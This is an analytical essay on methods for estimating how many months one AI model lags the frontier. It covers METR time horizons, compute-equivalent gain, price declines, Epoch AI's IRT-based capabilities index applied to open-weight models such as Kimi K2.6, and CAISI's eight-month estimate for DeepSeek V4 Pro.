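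This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because models share part of the error. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every model's horizon, and this error largely cancels in a ratio. Other errors affect only the leader. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks where it had done especially well. With the lower figure, the five-hour rival would be only a little over two months behind.

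Errors in the human times also affect the top models more. METR found that four out of five of its researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value. With errors that large, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. One correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If the follower's horizon stayed the same, a 30% cut to the leader's would shorten the lag by 2.2 months.

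Adding long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. When the January set increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of Opus 4.5's range fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. The November update extends the set further, but most people can't spend several weeks on a test, so the times for longer tasks tend to be estimated.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

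The time a task takes a person is only a stand-in for how hard it is for an AI. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours and GPT-2 tasks of two seconds, and described tasks that were 5,400 times longer as 5,400 times "harder". *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some tasks that take people a very long time.

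Even on METR's own tasks, equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and compared it with the human times. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improves at a steady pace, a leader will pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and the formula with a single doubling time will overstate lags there. First-crossing lags don't have this problem because any increasing rescaling of the horizon leaves them unchanged.

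The human times also depend on which people METR chooses. In a small experiment on real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The AI agents succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times.

METR accepts much of this. It describes a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal job. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It defends the measure by arguing that human time predicts AI success well on average, and that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the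 variation in average success rates. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels.

An independent check supports the second part of the defence. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

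This supports using ratios, since multiplying every human time by the same number leaves the ratio of two horizons unchanged. It is less reassuring about work unlike METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours was projected from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not measured by METR, so the projection may account for some of the discrepancy. In METR's November tests, models were also weak outside easily checked work. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

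### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is another measure with a true zero. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and colleagues, used it to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as teaching the model to use a web browser, or having it write many answers and choosing the best. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the gains in points were not comparable. The team instead estimated how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

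Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark, and a similar model with five times the training compute scores 55%. If a search tool raises the smaller model's score to 55%, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Squaring all the scores would not change this, because the two 55% scores would still be equal. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied had compute-equivalent gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Where a technique required further training, the cost was typically under 1% of the original training cost.

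The ratio-to-lag formula works here too, with the doubling time of training compute in place of D. If a developer doubled its training compute every six months, a gain of 5 would equal 14 months of that growth. But the developer could probably catch up sooner because it would also be improving its methods.

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one benchmark. A search tool, for example, may give a large gain on factual questions and none on algebra. Estimating the gain also requires a reliable curve of score against compute. Where that curve is nearly flat, as it is near a ceiling, a small improvement in score corresponds to a very large and very uncertain amount of compute.

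### The cost of a fixed score

A developer can also lead by offering the same performance for less money. To measure this, analysts pick a score and track the lowest price at which any model reaches it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this price falls about 13-fold a year, or halves every 3.2 months. A developer that charges four times the lowest price for a given score is therefore two halvings, or about six and a half months, behind on cost.

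Other estimates of the decline give different lags. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks found declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score chosen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

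| Fall in price per year | Halving time | Lag for a fourfold price difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 13-fold | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 40-fold | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 900-fold | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |

The analysts may disagree partly because they priced different things. Epoch AI's earlier analysis used the price per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If one model costs half as much per token as another but writes four times as many tokens to answer a question, it costs twice as much to use. Gundlach and colleagues used the price of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for the number of tokens each model uses.

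Like a compute-equivalent gain, the cost of reaching a fixed score doesn't depend on how the benchmark spaces its points, but it does depend on which score the analyst picks. A developer whose best model is months behind the frontier may still offer last year's level of performance at the lowest price. Developers can't be compared on cost at scores that only the leader has reached.

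## Epoch AI's lag between open-weight and closed models

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to an Epoch AI study published at the end of May. The study measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI needs a common scale because developers rarely run their models on exactly the same tests, and after a year or two a single test may be too easy for all the models.

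### Item response theory

Examiners use item response theory to compare pupils who took different exams. If Ana scores 60% on exam A and Ben scores 80% on exam B, Ben may be the better pupil, or exam B may be easier. If a third pupil, Carla, scores 50% on A and 90% on B, that suggests B is easier.

In the simplest version, the logit of a score is ability minus difficulty. If we set the difficulty of exam A to 0, Carla's 50% has a logit of 0, so her ability is 0. Her 90% on exam B has a logit of 2.2, so the difficulty of B is −2.2. Ana's 60% on A gives her an ability of 0.4. Ben's 80% on B has a logit of 1.4, so his ability is −2.2 + 1.4 = −0.8. Ana is therefore the stronger pupil, and Ben would probably have scored only about 31% on her exam.

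With hundreds of pupils and exams, no set of abilities and difficulties fits every score exactly, so a computer program searches for the values that fit best overall. We can still compare two pupils who have no exam in common, as long as other pupils link their exams.

The theory was originally about single questions, or items, and the curve gives the chance of a correct answer. The two-parameter version, which *A benchmark is a sensor* also discusses, adds a discrimination for each question:

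P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises around b, and the better the question separates test-takers just below that level from those just above it.

### From questions to whole benchmarks

The ECI treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a result anywhere between 0 and 1. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

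score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. The table shows expected scores on each.

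| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but nearly every model outside that narrow range scores close to 0% or 100%.

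To get an ECI under the current method, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's usable range. The program calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model, so the method includes no assumption that newer models are better or that open-weight models are behind.

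### How two anchor models fix the units

The scores alone can't determine the units of the scale. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the differences C_m − D_b stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, the predictions also stay the same.

Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit with the two anchors mentioned earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If x is a model's capability on the raw scale, then

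ECI = 130 + 20 × (x − x_Sonnet) / (x_GPT-5 − x_Sonnet).

One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. If the two models had been set at 0 and 100 instead, every gap would be five times as many points.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the logistic curve and on the assumption that one ability explains all the scores. When it launched the index, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held in 2026, an 8-point gap would mean the leader could manage tasks about three times as long.

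### The May 2026 algorithm

Epoch AI calculated a lag for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and then averaged them. For each day, the procedure is:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that date.
2. Go back through the history of the frontier, which is the list of models that had the highest ECI of any model at the time.
3. Find the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
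4. Count the days since that date.

The word "significantly" matters because every ECI is an estimate. Epoch AI measures the uncertainty in these estimates with the bootstrap. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the original set, with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the statistical model, which gives each AI model a slightly different ECI. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible ECIs for each AI model.

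The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of these samples, for example 50 out of 1,000. The comparison is paired, meaning Epoch AI compares the two models within the same sample. If a sample raises every recent model's score by 3 points, the difference between two recent models barely changes.

The lag still doesn't depend on how the ECI spaces its points, because the rule only counts the samples in which one model scores higher than the other.

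Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. The lag rose to six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap on the same day was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### Kimi K2.6 as a worked case

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI in the May data is 151.6, higher than that of any earlier open-weight model. This is above the 150.0 of GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025.

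No other closed model from the months in between reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took the lead on 7 October with 150.2, and GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 on 13 November, so Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score above Kimi K2.6's level. Epoch AI's later data, from September 2026, have the same sequence of leaders: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro.

The frontier was last no higher than Kimi K2.6 on 17 November 2025, 154 days before 20 April, so the strict lag was about five months. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro together kept the frontier at about 150 until mid-November, so a model at that level was still close to the best available three months after GPT-5 came out. Counting from GPT-5's release would include those three months and give a lag of more than eight months.

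The strict lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. When the study ended on 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the index, and its strict lag had reached 6.3 months. Unlike a comparison made on release day, an average over days includes this waiting time.

### How wider error bars shorten the lag

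Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 can score below Gemini 3 Pro as long as the difference is within the noise. If the difference between two models' scores is normally distributed across bootstrap samples, the weaker model scores higher in at least 5% of them whenever its deficit is no more than 1.645 standard errors.

The table applies this to every frontier model from October 2025 to Kimi K2.6's release. The fourth column gives the standard error needed for Kimi K2.6 to count as having caught up with each model, and the last column gives the lag that would result.

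| Frontier model | ECI | Kimi K2.6's deficit | Standard error needed | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | None | None | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 1.85 | 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 2.59 | 1.6 | 2.5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 4.29 | 2.6 | 2.0 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 5.03 | 3.1 | 1.5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 6.13 | 3.7 | None |

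With a standard error of 1 point, the lag is the same as under the strict rule. With 2 points it is halved, and with 4 points it disappears. The models are the same in all three cases, so the follower looks closer only because the scores are measured less precisely. This happens because the rule counts the follower as caught up whenever the leader is not significantly better.

Pairing the samples limits this effect, because much of the error seems to be shared between models. In the May data, most recent models have ranges that extend about 3 points below the central estimate and 7 or 8 above it, as would happen if resampling often moved the whole top of the scale upwards. Kimi K2.6's range runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and GPT-5.4 Pro's from 155.1 to 165.4. If their errors were independent, the difference between the two would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and Kimi K2.6 would have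 counted as level with the frontier on the day it came out.

By September, Kimi K2.6's range had narrowed to 149.4–152.6, with a central estimate of 151.0. Even if we treat the errors in the September data as independent, the model's score is statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 3 Pro's but clearly below GPT-5.2 Pro's. This gives a lag of 4.3 months, less than a month shorter than the strict result.

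The strict rule's weakness is that it treats even a lead of a tenth of a point as real. It is still better for comparing periods or groups of models, because its result doesn't automatically shrink when there are fewer benchmark scores. The 5% rule is more cautious and estimates how recently the frontier might plausibly have been at the follower's level.

### Comparison with the October 2025 study

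In its earlier study, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It reports the lag as three months in the headline. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Epoch AI describes the gap in 2026 as slightly larger, but the evidence for an increase is weak. The new estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the two estimates were averaged differently. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves over ECI values, so each point on the scale had equal weight. In May 2026, it averaged over days. If open-weight developers release nothing for four months, the May method counts every day of the wait, while the October method gives the wait no extra weight.

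Points from different dates aren't quite comparable either, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new scores arrive. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October data but less than 3 points below it in the May data, although GPT-5 was at 150 both times. A change from 7 points to 8 is small compared with revisions of that size.

The gap also varied a lot over the nearly three years covered by the average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. In contrast, the open-weight DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, and counted as level only because the difference was not statistically significant.

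### Converting points into months

The shortcut from the first section, dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress, gives a second estimate of the lag:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year.

Epoch AI's September analysis found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, 8 points correspond to 6.9 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6.0 to 9.4 months.

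The choice of anchors doesn't affect this result. If each point were a fifth as large, the gap would be 40 points and the pace 70 points a year, so the lag would still be 6.9 months. As before, the shortcut works only if the ECI is a true interval scale.

The lag in months also depends on the pace of progress used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put that pace at about 15 points a year after April 2024, which gives a lag of 6.4 months. The September analysis found a pace of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which would make the same gap a lag of 16 months.

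The 5% rule accounts for most of the difference between seven months and four months. The 8-point gap is a difference between central estimates, with no allowance for noise, so the strict lag of six months is the right comparison.

The uneven pace of progress can account for the remaining month. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which converts to 5.3 months, close to the strict lag of 5.1. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points and the converted lag to 6.6 months, but the strict lag grew by only three days because the release didn't change the date on which the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level.

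The two methods agree when the frontier rises steadily along its trend. When they disagree, the strict lag more directly measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The conversion is more sensitive to a recent leap by the leader, which may be what a reader wants to know about, but the months it gives for that leap are calculated from the average rate of progress, not observed.

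Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so treating the comparison as a measure of time gives a lag about twice as long as the headline result.

### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for the public ones. Second, the index covers only models with enough public scores, and the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

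The first problem affects the ability estimates. If Kimi K2.6's developers had raised its public scores by the equivalent of 2 ECI points without improving it more generally, its real level would be 149.6. GPT-5 was the first model above that level, in August 2025, so the strict lag on 20 April would be 8.4 months instead of 5.1. The frontier barely moved between August and November, so a small error in the score can change the lag by several months.

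The second problem is that the lag compares released models. That comparison suits a customer choosing between them, but it is less appropriate for estimating how far one laboratory's research is ahead of another's.

Missing data can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that several new open-weight models did not yet have enough scores for an ECI but probably improved on DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. One of its examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, later scored slightly below DeepSeek-R1, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July 2025, scored 3.6 points above it in the May 2026 data.

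### Lags in cybersecurity and other fields

Epoch AI also calculates a separate index for cybersecurity, the Cyber ECI. It uses the same kind of statistical model but includes many cybersecurity benchmarks that are not in the general index, and Epoch AI scales the results to the same level as the general ECI. For such indexes, an AI model normally needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field.

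According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI in October 2026. Its score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This is a backward-looking lag for a single model, whereas the May study's four-month lag is an average over 148 days with an allowance for noise. The six-month lag under the strict rule may be a fairer comparison. If so, open-weight models are not clearly further behind in cybersecurity than in general.

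Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, depending on the type of task, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

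Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Such differences are a problem for the assumption that each model has a single ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead gives each model four abilities, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. An open-weight model could then have a different lag on each ability. A single ECI lag would lie somewhere among these four, depending on which benchmarks the index includes.

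## The US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in late April 2026. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results, as CAISI read them, implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a lag of three to six months.

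The two-month and eight-month figures both come from matching V4 Pro to an American model of similar ability. In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The figure of three to six months applies only to reasoning benchmarks. On those, *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Commentators soon applied the figure to the whole model. For example, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes it as the model's overall lag and adds that the gap "feels further".

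### One difficulty per task

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it applies the theory to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It uses the one-parameter version, in which the logit of a model's chance of success equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, with no slope parameter. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI's method gives each task its own difficulty, which captures part of what Epoch AI's slopes capture, because a benchmark's slope partly reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The method does not account for the possibility that some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than others do.

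Leaving out the slope also changes how much each task counts. Let x be 1 if the model solved a task and 0 if it failed, let p be the predicted chance of success, and let w be the task's weight. With the standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, the best-fitting ability is the one at which

sum of w × (x − p) over all tasks = 0.

The expected weighted total then equals the actual weighted total. Two models that attempt the same tasks and earn the same weighted total therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they solved. If the fit includes slopes, each term is also multiplied by the task's slope, so the data partly determine which tasks count most. Without slopes, the evaluator alone sets the weights. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

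### What the points mean

CAISI published these estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Estimated ability | Difference from V4 Pro | Odds of success relative to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | +460 | 14 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | +199 | 3.1 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 times |

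The scores are labelled "IRT-estimated Elo" because they use the same unit as chess ratings, although the models never compete directly. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds of success, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving the same task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. The range is 11 to 18 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. (The May evaluation describes 200 points as threefold odds, which is the square root of 10 rounded down.) As with Arena ratings, the zero is arbitrary, so the ratio of V4 Pro's 800 to GPT-5.5's 1,260, or 63%, is meaningless.

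Fourteenfold odds make a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others. On a task where V4 Pro has a 10% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. Where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has 93%, and where V4 Pro has 90%, GPT-5.5 has 99%.

Benchmark scores show a smaller ratio because they average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose V4 Pro solves 90% of the easy half of a test and 10% of the hard half, for a score of 50%. A model with 14 times the odds of solving each task would solve 99% and 61%, for a score of 80%. The odds calculated from the two overall scores differ by a factor of only 4.

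Of the three American models in the table, GPT-5.4 mini scored closest to V4 Pro, and the 51-point difference is within the combined error. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini for its cost comparison. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven.

### From 800 points to eight months

A lag of eight months can be calculated from these scores in two ways. The first counts from the release of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro. The second fits a straight line through each country's frontier models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI's chart uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and shows the American frontier leading by roughly eight months. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from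 the same country, and starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with reasoning.

A lag measured between trend lines depends on the scale, as does a lag interpolated between two releases. Trend lines also smooth over periods when the frontier did not advance.

On Epoch AI's index, the closed frontier stayed at about GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 (see the previous section). If the same is true on CAISI's scale, a follower slightly below GPT-5 in late April 2026 was eight and a half months behind by first crossing, while one slightly above it was only about five months behind. V4 Pro's error range may well include both scores. Part of the difference between CAISI's eight-month estimate and Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 (four months, or six under its strict rule) could therefore come from how each organisation counts.

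However, the noise in V4 Pro's score is too small to reduce the estimated lag from eight months to two. V4 Pro would need another 199 points to match Opus 4.6, which is seven times the margin of error on its score. The 460-point gap to GPT-5.5 also makes V4 Pro look further behind in time than it was, because 261 of those points separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months before GPT-5.5.

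### The tests that made the difference

The next table shows the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published V4 Pro's scores. The benchmarks are weighted so that the five domains count equally, and the last column multiplies each weight by GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro. The lag chart uses somewhat different weights because it also includes other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Contribution to GPT-5.5's lead |
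|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 7.8 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% | 6.6 points |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% | 3.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% | 0.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% | 0.6 points |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 0.5 points |
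| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% | 0.2 points |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 0.2 points |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 points |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. These two tests and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have half of the total weight but account for 17.8 points of GPT-5.5's 20-point lead.

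V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 on the other six benchmarks. It is ahead on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, one point behind on GPQA Diamond and five points behind on SWE-bench Verified. If software, science and mathematics have equal weight, V4 Pro averages 84.1% and Opus 4.6 averages 84.7%. Based on these six tests alone, the estimated lag would be around two months, although scores on the mathematics tests are too close to the ceiling to separate good models well.

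In an earlier evaluation, published in December 2025, CAISI reported scores for GPT-5, which V4 Pro supposedly resembles, on four of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 evaluation | V4 Pro, May 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

V4 Pro is ahead on all four. The test conditions may have changed between the two evaluations, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where the software and token budget affect scores. Still, V4 Pro's overall match with GPT-5 must depend heavily on its weaker results on other tests, most likely those for hacking, porting and abstract reasoning.

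### How two suites give the same model two lags

Only GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified appear in both CAISI's table and DeepSeek's main comparison. DeepSeek's other tests cover factual questions, competitive programming, very long documents and web browsing, among other things. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro scores higher on eight of them and comes within half a point of Opus 4.6 on three more.

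The lag varies even within DeepSeek's report. On Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, V4 Pro has a rating of 3,206 and GPT-5.4 has 3,168, so V4 Pro does not lag behind that model. On 30 coding tasks taken from the work of DeepSeek's engineers, V4 Pro solved 67% and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 70%. That would suggest a lag of at least five months, although the two scores differ by only one task.

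A simple model shows how these separate lags combine. Suppose the leader's score in domain k rises by v_k points a month, and the follower's score there equals the leader's score from ℓ_k months ago. In a suite that gives domain k the weight w_k, the follower's average score equals the leader's average from

lag = (sum of w_k × v_k × ℓ_k) / (sum of w_k × v_k)

months ago. The overall lag is an average of the separate lags, but each one counts in proportion to both the domain's weight and the leader's pace there.

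Suppose a follower is two months behind in science, where the leader gains 1 point a month, and ten months behind in hacking, where the leader gains 4. With equal weights, the overall lag is (1 × 2 + 4 × 10) / 5, or 8.4 months. If science has 90% of the weight, the lag falls to 4.5 months. Neither result is wrong, and no choice of scale would reconcile them, because the two suites measure different mixtures of skills. Domains where the leader improves quickly dominate the result, so adding more science tests would change little if the two domains kept equal weights.

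CAISI's suite gives a lot of weight to hacking and abstract reasoning, where the best American scores had recently jumped. GPT-5.5 scored 25 points higher than Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 16 points higher on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

### Disputes about how CAISI ran the tests

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large gap to the same three benchmarks and object to each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and extrapolated the results for the rest. PortBench is private. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are averages over tasks, which is not how the official leaderboard calculates them.

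The ARC-AGI-2 objection has little effect on the lag, since CAISI scored every model in its table the same way. The extrapolation is a more serious problem. Item response theory can estimate ability from a subset of tasks because it accounts for their difficulty, so a partial run doesn't necessarily bias the result. But the 32% is partly a prediction from the ability model it is supposed to support. It is also the only cybersecurity result in the published table, and even the July assessment lists it without a margin of error.

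PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check its tasks or marking, but developers can't train on them either. Open-weight models tend to score worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. However, that can't fully explain the differences in the table, because the largest is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public.

A model can also score badly because the tester set it up wrongly. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, getting 90% against the 90.1% reported in *DeepSeek-V4*. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence for tasks in which it works as an agent, because GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions.

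SWE-bench Verified is a better check on agents, and there CAISI's results differ from DeepSeek's. CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro, compared with 80.6% in DeepSeek's report. For Opus 4.6, the two figures are 79% and 80.8%. The government's set-up therefore seems to have lowered V4 Pro's score by almost 7 points and Opus 4.6's by less than 2. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 2.8 points, so some of this difference could be chance. If the set-up did put V4 Pro at a disadvantage, it could also have lowered the model's scores on PortBench and the hacking challenges.

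One possible cause is the token budget. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less, so a model that writes long chains of reasoning would use up the budget sooner, even if its tokens are cheap. DeepSeek instead allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens.

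Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would run each model in the software it was trained to use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, with prompts suited to that model. They point out that benchmarks run in simple set-ups suggest AI can't port applications between programming languages, although developers have already used it to port Bun, a large JavaScript project, from Zig to Rust. A common set-up and budget make scores easier to compare, but models may be able to do better under other conditions. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

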